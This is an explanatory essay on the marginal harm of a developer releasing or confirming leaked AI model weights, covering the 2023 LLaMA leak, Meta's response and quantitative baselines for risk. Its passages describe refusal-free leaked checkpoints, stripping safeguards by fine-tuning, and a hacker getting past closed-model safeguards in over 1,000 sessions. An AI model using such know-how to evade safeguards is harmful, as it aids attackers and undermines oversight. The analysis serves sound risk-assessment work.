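# Marginal harm from releasing or confirming leaked AI model weights

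## Leaked weights and the argument that a release changes nothing

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. What it learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking the developer. Most of the leading AI companies therefore keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights are available for download.

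Sometimes a person with access to a model's weights copies the files and posts them without permission. Others download and repost them, and the developer has to decide what to do about copies it no longer controls. It can say nothing, try to get the files removed, confirm that they are genuine, or release the model itself. Some argue that the choice hardly matters by then, because anyone who wants to do harm with the files can already get them. How far that is true depends partly on what someone can do with the leaked files.

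### What weights are and what it takes to run them

Weights alone cannot generate text. A user also needs code that implements the model's architecture, meaning the exact order in which the program combines the weights with its input. The user needs the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. With any other numbering, the weights produce nonsense. Finally, the user needs hardware, usually graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold all the weights at once.

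A model's code, tokenizer and weights can be distributed separately. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Anyone could read the code for running them, but Meta emailed approved applicants links to the tokenizer and weights, according to *LLaMA*, the instruction page that accompanied the code. The instructions call for one process for the smallest model and eight in parallel for the largest, each normally on its own GPU.

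At the usual precision each weight takes two bytes, so the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, needs about 130 gigabytes of memory. The four sizes together have about 118 billion weights, or some 236 gigabytes, which agrees with the 240-gigabyte download Simon Willison describes in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*. A quantised copy stores each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the largest LLaMA shrinks to roughly 33 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Willison ran the two smallest models on a laptop with llama.cpp, a free program first released on 10 March 2023. A model has to be converted only once. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, TheBloke offers *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*, a quantised copy of the largest LLaMA that a user can start with a single command.

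A leaked file may also come from an unfinished model. Developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training. Most training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining lacks the rest of pretraining and all of the fine-tuning. The remaining pretraining can improve a model considerably. In *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that their 7-billion-weight model was still improving after a trillion tokens. A model without fine-tuning is clumsier to use, but it also has no trained refusals to remove. LLaMA had completed its pretraining but had no fine-tuning for conversation. The alleged Anthropic checkpoint of November 2026 would be unfinished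 and quantised, if burner22, in *numbat*, described it truthfully.

### Leaks of other things

News reports use the word "leak" for several kinds of events. Anthropic had three in the spring of 2026, none of which exposed model weights, as far as the reports show. In March, a misconfigured publishing system exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the company's Mythos model, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, but not the underlying model's weights, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. In April, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly used Mythos itself, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according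 to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

The Discord group used the model on computers that other people ran, and a company can end that kind of access by closing an account. Theirs is the case most easily confused with a leak of weights, because they were able to use the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that once weights are widely available, the developer and the hosting sites can stop further downloads from those sites. The developer cannot revoke the copies that people already have, does not by default see how they use them, and cannot stop them from using fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. The paper is mainly about models whose developers published them on purpose, but the same technical facts hold for a stolen copy.

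### The LLaMA leak and Meta's response

LLaMA is the best-known leak of a language model. The order of events was more complicated than Meta open-sourcing a model by accident, which is how many people still remember it.

Meta announced the LLaMA models on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it argued that restricted access to large models was holding back research into their faults, such as bias and false information. It would give the weights to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, deciding case by case and under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said these limits were meant to prevent misuse. The models performed well for their size, and Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks while being less than a tenth as large.

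The restriction held for a week, until someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central server to switch off. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone also filed a request on Meta's code page to add the torrent to the official instructions.

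Three days later, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the files, gave a detailed account in *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*, which he posted on GitHub as shawwn. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, but he found the leaker's own download link from Meta among the pieces that had already arrived. The link still worked and was far faster, so he told everyone about it. Meta shut it within two hours. Presser then spent about 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads, and pointed his download script at the copy. He assumed that thousands of people had used it, but this is his own account, and nobody counted the downloads.

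Having the files was not enough to get good text out of them. Early users complained on Twitter that the model was poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After changing them, he thought the output was close to GPT-3's. He also said that a single A100, a data-centre GPU that cost about $2 an hour to rent, could run the largest model. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so this can only be true of a copy at reduced precision.

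Meta said on Monday 6 March that it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. Its statement acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that Meta did not deny the leak. When The Verge asked whether the files were authentic and where they had come from, Meta refused to answer. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched.

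Meanwhile, Meta was trying to get copies taken down. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, reported a takedown request from Meta and invited both sides to explain themselves in public. On 20 March an agent for Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the code-sharing site, about the repository that held Presser's download script. In the notice, Meta (2023) named LLaMA as its property. GitHub acted against 403 repositories the next day, because the agent had alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made infringed in the same way. So within three weeks of the leak, Meta had declined to tell a reporter whether the files were real and had also demanded the removal of a script for downloading them, on the ground that it owned their contents.

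On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their US Senate letter (2023), they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They complained that the model had few safeguards and, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to limit the damage, and whether it had tracked how people used the model. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming the company's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

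On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and most commercial use (Meta, 2023). It supplied weights and starting code for the base model and for versions fine-tuned for conversation, along with a guide to responsible use and a policy that prohibited certain uses. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA.

Llama 2 was the successor to the leaked model. Meta trained it between January and July 2023, according to the model's information sheet, *Llama 2 7b*, so training was still under way when the first model's finished weights appeared on 4chan. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion weights, compared with 65 billion for the largest version of the first model. Meta did not respond to the leak by publishing the leaked files for everyone, so what people did with Llama 2 after July is weak evidence of what publishing those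 files would have added.

### What a developer can do about a leak

A developer in Meta's position has roughly six options. It can say nothing, leaving outsiders to work out whether the files are real. It can deny that the files are its model. It can ask hosting sites to remove them, normally by claiming copyright. It can confirm that the files are genuine without publishing anything, as the French company Mistral did in early 2024 after a copy of one of its models appeared under the name Miqu. It can endorse their use, for instance by granting a licence after the fact. Or it can officially release the weights itself, with a licence and usually with documentation and supporting files.

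In practice these options overlap. Meta issued a carefully worded refusal to confirm the leak, but it also sent takedown requests that came close to confirming it, since a company can hardly demand the removal of a file as its own property while treating the file's origin as uncertain. The options also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A company that stays silent can still confirm later, and one that has confirmed can still publish the weights, but it can't take back a confirmation once people have read it or withdraw weights after an official release.

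### The argument

The claim that a release changes nothing concerns the last three options: confirmation, endorsement and official release. Parts of the argument appeared within weeks of the LLaMA leak. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, described a similar irony, in which bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. These remarks could easily suggest that Meta might as well release the model to everyone. The full argument has five premises and a two-stage conclusion.

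1. Nobody can recall the weights. Copies exist on machines that the developer does not control and cannot find.
2. The right comparison is a world in which the leak persists. Since the developer cannot bring back the world before the leak, harm that the leaked copies would cause anyway does not count against the release.
3. Those who would misuse the weights have them already or can get them.
4. Confirmation tells those people nothing useful. They can test the files themselves, or they do not care who made them.
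5. The decision affects nothing beyond this model. It does not make later leaks more likely, and it does not alter how other developers or lawmakers behave.

So the marginal harm of the release, the harm it adds to what would have happened without it, is negligible.

6. Release is therefore acceptable.

Suppose that on 7 March 2023 someone at Meta had argued for dropping the application form. Meta cannot take down the torrent, they might have said, and Presser's copy is online. A spammer who wants LLaMA can have it by tonight, and Di Ferrante has already confirmed that it is genuine. Posting the same files on Meta's own site would therefore give the spammer nothing new, but it would let researchers who are still waiting for an email have the model.

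Evidence could in principle settle four of the five premises. The first is about copying, the third and fourth are about what would-be wrongdoers have and know, and the fifth is about everybody else. The second premise is a choice about what to measure the harm against, and other people have chosen differently. Blumenthal and Hawley compared LLaMA's release with a world in which Meta had never handed out the weights at all, which makes the company responsible for everything the leak made possible. Kapoor and colleagues' six-step framework for assessing open models compares the risk of misuse with the risk from closed models and existing technology, such as web search.

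The argument requires the added harm to be small enough to ignore, though not zero. Whether it is that small depends on the premises taken together, because the little harm left over under the third, fourth and fifth adds up. The last step moves from a finding about consequences to the conclusion that the act is permissible. It relies on an assumption that people who make the argument seldom state: that if an act adds almost no harm, there is no other good reason against it.

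## What marginal risk means

The claim that a release adds almost no harm is about marginal risk, which is the risk an action adds compared with a stated alternative, or baseline. Absolute risk is the total. If criminals would cause 80 serious harms next year without a new model and 82 with it, the absolute risk with the model is 82 harms a year and the marginal risk of releasing it is two. Counting harms is not enough, because some are worse than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

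Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. There is therefore little evidence for estimating absolute risk. But an experimenter can compare how long it takes to write a fraudulent email with and without a language model, even though nobody knows how many people will attempt fraud with one next year.

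Estimates of marginal risk depend on the baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baselines include existing AI systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing the increase in risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

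### Risk, capability and uplift

A model's capability is what it can do and how well. Most leading developers have safety policies that require stronger precautions once a model crosses a capability threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability is only a source of risk. Measuring capability leaves out how criminals behave, whom they target, and what has to happen between a model's output and any damage.

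If Meta had posted the leaked LLaMA files on its own site, the model's capability would have stayed the same, but the number of people running it might have changed. Anyone who measures risk by capability would therefore conclude that the release was harmless without looking at any evidence about those people.

Uplift is the improvement a tool gives someone at a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers can measure it in an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. A model can give its users a great deal of uplift while its release adds no risk, if everyone who would misuse it already has it. A release that gives each person less uplift can also add more risk, if it reaches many more people. For example, if a release gives 10,000 new people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance each of causing a serious harm, it adds 0.1 expected harms.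 That is ten times as many as if it gave ten new people an extra 1 in 1,000 chance each.

### Six steps for assessing an open model

Researchers have often reached opposite conclusions about the dangers of open models. Kapoor and colleagues think this is partly because the researchers were answering different parts of the question. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the risk this adds depends on how much of that information is already on the web. Their framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps. Spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to the victim, illustrates each step.

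1. *Threat identification.* The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have. Here they might be scammers with little technical skill who leave the writing to a model.
2. *Existing risk.* How much harm does spear phishing already do without open models?
3. *Existing defences.* These include the filters in email services and the warnings in operating systems, and the analyst needs to know how well they work.
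4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst looks for harm that open models add on top of the existing risk and in spite of the existing defences. A filter that catches a scam may catch it whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. *Ease of defence.* Defenders will adapt to whatever is new, sometimes by using AI themselves, and the assessment should allow for that.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as the cost of running a model or how quickly criminals take up new tools.

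Kapoor and colleagues then picked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven misuses commonly associated with open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Hazell's 2023 spear-phishing study clearly identified the threat and gave examples of successful scams, but it had little on how well existing protections work and no analysis of how an open model would help a scammer get past them. A 2023 paper on pandemic viruses by Gopal and others made no comparison with information already online.

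The one complete study was a 2023 paper on child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they analysed was photorealistic and computer-generated. They gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of image models with open weights. They also explained the shortcomings of each possible defence they considered, including removing known abuse images from training data.

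Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken. They did not select studies for comparing open models with anything else, so they marked some down for lacking a comparison that the researchers may never have intended to make. Their result shows that good evidence of added risk was scarce in early 2024, not that the added risk was small. Such evidence remains scarce. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

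### Software flaws and sexual images in early 2024

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also published their own preliminary assessments of two misuses and reached very different conclusions about them.

One was the automated search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models here to be low. Attackers had long had automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to do it. Closed models offered similar help. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both models found it. A company running a closed model could in theory block such requests, but it would struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work. Defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws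 first, and they often had better access to the systems.

The other was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or altered without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here. People had used Photoshop for this abuse for years, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older face-swapping techniques. But people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared a fine-tuned model, others could use it without any special skill. The harm was already well documented, and defence looked difficult because many of the models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, though platforms could still act against versions tailored for abuse and against the images themselves.

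The low rating given to software flaws in 2024 is no guide to the risk from a capable model that leaks in late 2026. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their advantage in access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now find previously unknown vulnerabilities. Their main example is defensive, a Google agent called Big Sleep that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025, but they warn that similar tools may help attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term. Zhang also notes that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from public release because of its cybersecurity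 capabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues describe the limits of their framework. It has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, or against what people lose if the developer keeps the model closed. It also covers only risks that people have already identified. And an analyst may identify a good defence that nobody puts in place, because it needs developers, social media companies and model-sharing sites to act together.

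### Applying the definition to a leak

After a leak, the model itself is already circulating, so the framework's comparison with closed models and older technology has to change. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on publishing research, uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the extent to which attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. For a leak, the equivalent is the share of people who would have a working copy of the model even if the developer did nothing.

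That share is unlikely to be either zero or 100%. When hosting sites remove a model, according to Bengio and colleagues, they put a significant barrier in the way of many casual wrongdoers, while motivated ones can still get copies from elsewhere. An official release would lower the barrier for the casual group. How much harm that adds depends on how many people get past it and what they can then do:

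> extra expected harm = (number of potential misusers × rise in the share with a working copy × added chance of harm per person with access), summed over types of actor, − harm prevented by defenders

A potential misuser is someone who would try to do harm with the model if they had it. A working copy is one that person can run, which takes more than having the files. The added chance of harm is that person's chance of causing a serious harm with the model minus their chance with the next best tool. The final term covers only the harm that defenders prevent because of the release. It excludes harm prevented by security teams that already work with the leaked copy, but teams that refuse to touch stolen files may add a good deal to it.

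Murray and colleagues use a similar calculation for cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The formula for a leak combines attempts and success into one yearly chance, and counts harms instead of adding up damage. It also includes the share of people with a working copy. In the companion paper on cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. After a leak, only some attackers have the model, and the effect of an official release depends largely on how many still don't.

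An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a leaked model if they could. Of these, 60% can use the leaked copy and 85% could use an official one. Each person's yearly chance of causing serious harm is 1 in 10,000 with the model and 1 in 20,000 with the next best tool, so access to the model adds 1 in 20,000 to that chance. The example assumes that defenders gain nothing from the release.

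| Situation | Misusers with a working copy | Expected serious harms a year | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0 | 0.05 | |
| Leak only | 600 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Leak and official release | 850 | 0.0925 | 0.0125 |

The release gives 250 more people a working copy. At 1/20,000 expected harms per person per year, that adds 0.0125 expected harms a year, or one every 80 years on average. The leak alone had added 0.03, so the release accounts for a little under a third of the combined 0.0425. Whether 0.0125 is negligible depends on the harm. Few people would worry about one extra stolen payroll every 80 years, but an extra epidemic at the same rate would be a very strong reason against the release.

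On these numbers, a release would add harm even though most of the 1,000 would-be misusers can already run the leaked copy, because some of the other 400 have not given up for good. It would add no harm if all 1,000 could already use the leaked copy, or if the model were no better for their purposes than what they already have. The net effect would also be zero if defenders who had avoided the leaked files used the official ones to prevent one serious harm every 80 years.

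### Why the types of actor matter

The example assumes that all 1,000 people are equally dangerous, but those who can't get a leaked model to work are probably less capable than those who can. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 are skilled and 900 are not. All the skilled people and 500 of the unskilled can already run the leaked copy, which makes 600 as before. An official release would let 250 more unskilled people run the model, bringing the total to the same 850. If access adds 1 in 4,000 to a skilled person's yearly chance of causing harm and 1 in 100,000 to an unskilled person's, the leak still adds 0.03 expected harms a year. The release adds only 0.0025, a fifth of the earlier figure, because all 250 newcomers are unskilled.

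This is why the formula needs a separate calculation for each type of actor. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams that can retrain a model fully, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Zhang argues for describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and how much time they are willing to spend. With the same leaked files, a patient group with little money might face quite different obstacles from a rich group in a hurry.

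### What the formula leaves out

Counting harmful incidents is enough to measure marginal risk only if the incidents are about equally bad. A model might leave the number of ransomware attacks unchanged but help criminals choose richer victims and demand more from them. An analyst who expects this has to multiply the number of attacks by the damage per attack, as Murray and colleagues do.

The formula also counts only newcomers. People who could already run the leaked copy might do better with an official one, for instance because it comes with better instructions. In the original example, if the release raised each of the 600 existing users' yearly chance of causing harm from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, it would add 0.006 expected harms a year, about half of what the newcomers add.

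People also do not act separately. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download. If one of the 600 does this with the leaked files, the share with a working copy rises above 60% without the developer's help, and an official release then adds less. But if the official files enable someone to make a version that is much easier to use, the release may add far more than 250 people. These may include people outside the original 1,000 who had never considered such a crime.

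Some harm happens without anyone misusing the model. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which is likely to do more damage as more people use a model. They also note that two models with slightly different strengths could do more harm together than either could alone. In that case "the next best tool" is a poor comparison, since the attacker would use both. A series of releases can also add substantial risk even if each release adds little.

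Finally, the inputs are very uncertain. If both the number of misusers and the added chance of harm in the original example were ten times too low, the release would add 1.25 harms a year. If both were ten times too high, it would add one every 8,000 years. Murray and colleagues account for this by asking experts for a range as well as a best guess, then simulating thousands of combinations to see how far the total could vary. They tested their review process by giving one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three. Experts on cybercrime can draw on a long record of incidents, but nobody counted how many people downloaded LLaMA from Presser's copy or how many of them got it to run.

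## Choosing the baseline for comparison

In the invented example, an official release adds 0.0125 expected serious harms a year compared with a leak that the developer leaves alone. Other reasonable baselines give figures from zero to 0.0725 for the same release and the same 1,000 would-be misusers.

| Baseline | Question it suits | Harms a year without the release | Harms the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
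| No AI, only web search and textbooks | How much harm has AI added altogether? | 0.02 | 0.0725 |
| The world before the leak | How much harm follows from losing control of the weights? | 0.05 | 0.0425 |
| A leak that prompt takedowns shrink | What could the developer have prevented by acting early? | 0.07 | 0.0225 |
| A leak that persists with no action | Is releasing now worse than doing nothing? | 0.08 | 0.0125 |
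| The leak, plus an equally able closed model with leaky safeguards | Could misusers get the same help from a company's website? | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| The leak, plus an equally able open model in four months | How long will the release make a difference? | 0.088 | 0.004 |
| The leak, plus an equally able open model today | Does the release make any difference? | 0.0925 | 0 |

These figures depend on a few more assumptions. With only web search and textbooks, each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing serious harm each year. Quick takedowns keep the share of misusers with a working copy to 40% instead of 60%. The closed model gives everyone half the extra help that an unrestricted copy would. The rival open model reaches the same 850 people as an official release would.

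In every row except the one with the closed model, the total after the release is 0.0925 harms a year. Changing the baseline changes only how much of that total is attributed to the release.

### The leak as it stands and the world before it

The second premise of the argument that a release changes nothing is broadly right for a developer deciding whether to publish. The 600 people who can use the leaked copy will do the same harm with it whatever the developer decides.

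Using the persisting leak as the baseline still requires a forecast of how many people will have a working copy over the coming year if the developer does nothing. Because leaks grow, that may be far more than have one today. Anyone who counted working copies of LLaMA in the first days of its leak, before llama.cpp made it practical to run on laptops, would have underestimated the persisting leak and so overestimated the added harm of a release. In the invented example, if only 30% of misusers had a working copy on the day of the decision, an analyst who assumed that share would stay the same would estimate that a release adds 0.0275 harms a year, more than twice the correct figure.

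The world before the leak is the better comparison for assigning blame, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were doing over LLaMA. A company that lost its weights through poor security is responsible for the 0.03 harms a year that the leak adds, and if it then publishes them, it is responsible for another 0.0125. Neither harm excuses the other, whatever their relative size. But an argument against publishing that uses the combined 0.0425 counts harm from the leak that keeping quiet cannot prevent.

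The same baseline suits a company deciding how much to spend on security before anything has leaked. If the yearly chance of a leak is 10%, the expected number of harms is 0.003 for each year that a leaked copy circulates. It rises to 0.00425 if the company would respond to a leak by publishing.

### When the developer shaped the leak

The persisting leak is a convenient baseline for a developer that already wanted to publish the weights. The developer can ignore the leak for six months, let the copies spread, and then correctly point out that nearly everyone who wants the model has it.

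Suppose that takedown notices on the first day would have held the share with a working copy to 40%. Compared with that, an official release would have added 0.0225 harms a year. After six months without notices, so many people have copies that late notices could only hold the share to 55%. The release now adds 0.015 harms a year compared with late notices and 0.0125 compared with doing nothing. Waiting has made the release look up to 44% less harmful, although it leads to the same outcome.

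The missing harm comes from the earlier decision to do nothing, which raised the share from 40% to 60% and so added 0.01. A developer that judges its neglect and its release separately can find each tolerable without considering their combined harm of 0.0225.

The objection shows that "no action" is the wrong comparison if something better is still possible. The developer should compare the release with the best alternative it has left, which here is a late round of takedowns, with a figure of 0.015. The objection does not show that the developer should refuse to publish today because of what it failed to do in the spring. Anyone judging the developer's conduct as a whole, or writing rules in advance, should set the baseline at the day the developer learned of the leak. A rule that sets it at the day of release rewards developers for waiting.

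How much this matters depends on how well takedowns work. Police operations against malware offer a rough comparison. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes how several criminal services returned after Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, disrupted them. Bumblebee was back within five months and SystemBC within three. But criminals who had relied on disrupted services had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around alternatives, and dealers became warier about whom they sold to.

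The comparison probably makes takedowns of weights look more effective than they are. A malware service stops working when the police seize its servers, but someone who has already downloaded a model can run it on their own server. Takedowns mostly affect people who don't have a copy yet, which is why a takedown's value falls so quickly after a leak. On the other hand, malware sellers come back because they can make a lot of money, while a volunteer who hosts a stolen model for free may give up sooner.

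### Web search, textbooks and closed models

A baseline without AI is useful mainly because it stays fixed. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps growing. In the invented example, other AI tools had already raised expected annual harm from 0.02 to 0.05 before any leak, and a series of comparisons with the latest model would never show that increase. Anyone measuring how AI has changed the risk of a particular crime should therefore compare AI with web search and textbooks.

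This baseline overstates how much harm depends on a developer's decision to publish a leaked model. Of the 0.0725 harms in the first row of the table, 0.03 come from other people's AI tools and 0.03 from the leak. Only the remaining 0.0125 depend on the developer's decision.

A closed model is a more realistic alternative for most misusers, since they can open an account today. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users. These defences make a closed model less useful to a criminal than the weights of an equally capable model, and the size of the difference depends on how often they fail.

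Uren describes a case in which the safeguards on two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, hardly worked. A hacker used the models to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine breaches of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren attributes this to developers being unable to tell criminal hacking from authorised security testing unless they know what the user intends. If everyone who wanted to misuse these models could get past their safeguards as easily, publishing weights of similar ability would add little harm. However, one successful hacker is poor evidence of how often safeguards fail, because people who gave up after a refusal leave no successful attacks for researchers to study.

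A closed model used as the baseline can also become safer after the release. If its safeguards let through half of the extra help, an official release adds about 0.006 harms a year. If its developer then improves the filters so that only a tenth gets through, the same release adds about 0.011. Because published weights cannot be taken back, it is risky to justify releasing them by citing weak safeguards that another company may soon fix.

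### Open models of similar ability

An open-weight model that is already available is a stronger baseline, because nobody can withdraw it either. If people who would misuse the leaked model can do just as well with another set of weights, they gain nothing from official copies.

Lacking safeguards would not make the leaked model unusual. GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. A leaked checkpoint with no trained refusals would differ greatly from a well-guarded closed model, but much less from these open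 models.

The open model used as the baseline has to be as good as the leaked one at the particular harm in question, and the same people have to be able to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. A leaked model small enough for a single GPU might be better than any open model its users can run, even if larger open models easily beat it.

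People who lack the hardware to run a large open model can pay a hosting company to run it for them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated hosts know which models their customers are using, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. That monitoring would not cover a small model running on someone's own computer. For the unskilled newcomers who benefit most from an official release, the relevant baseline is therefore often the best model that runs on a home computer, which the headline comparisons usually leave out.

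### How far open models lag behind

If no open model matches the leaked one yet, one probably will soon. An official release then only brings the harm forward. In the invented example, a release that makes a difference for four months out of twelve adds 0.0125 × 4/12, or about 0.004 harms.

The release adds less harm because someone else will soon do most of the same damage, not because the world is safer. Without a release, the year's total expected harm rises from 0.08 to 0.088, because once the rival arrives, expected harm runs at 0.0925 a year whatever the developer does.

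Researchers usually estimate the wait from the lag between open and closed models. A lag of four months means that the best open model matches the best closed model of four months ago. They measure it on very different tests:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares overall benchmark scores and counts the days an open model took to reach a score that a closed model had already reached.
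- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks progress in AI, collects separate estimates for cybersecurity, visual reasoning and general ability.
- AISI gives models short hacking problems and longer simulated attacks.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work.
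- *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

The last column of the table below applies each lag to the invented example, assuming the leaked model is exactly as good as a closed model launched on the day of the official release.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | Harms the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
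| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 0.003 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | 0.006 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | 0.004 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | 0.005 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | 0.007 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 0.006–0.007 |
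| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | 0.004–0.007 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | 0.004–0.006 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 0.008–0.010 |

The choice of test changes the estimated lag by a factor of about three. An analyst worried about hacking should use the lag in cybersecurity, which in late 2026 was roughly twice Raschka's overall figure for the best open model.

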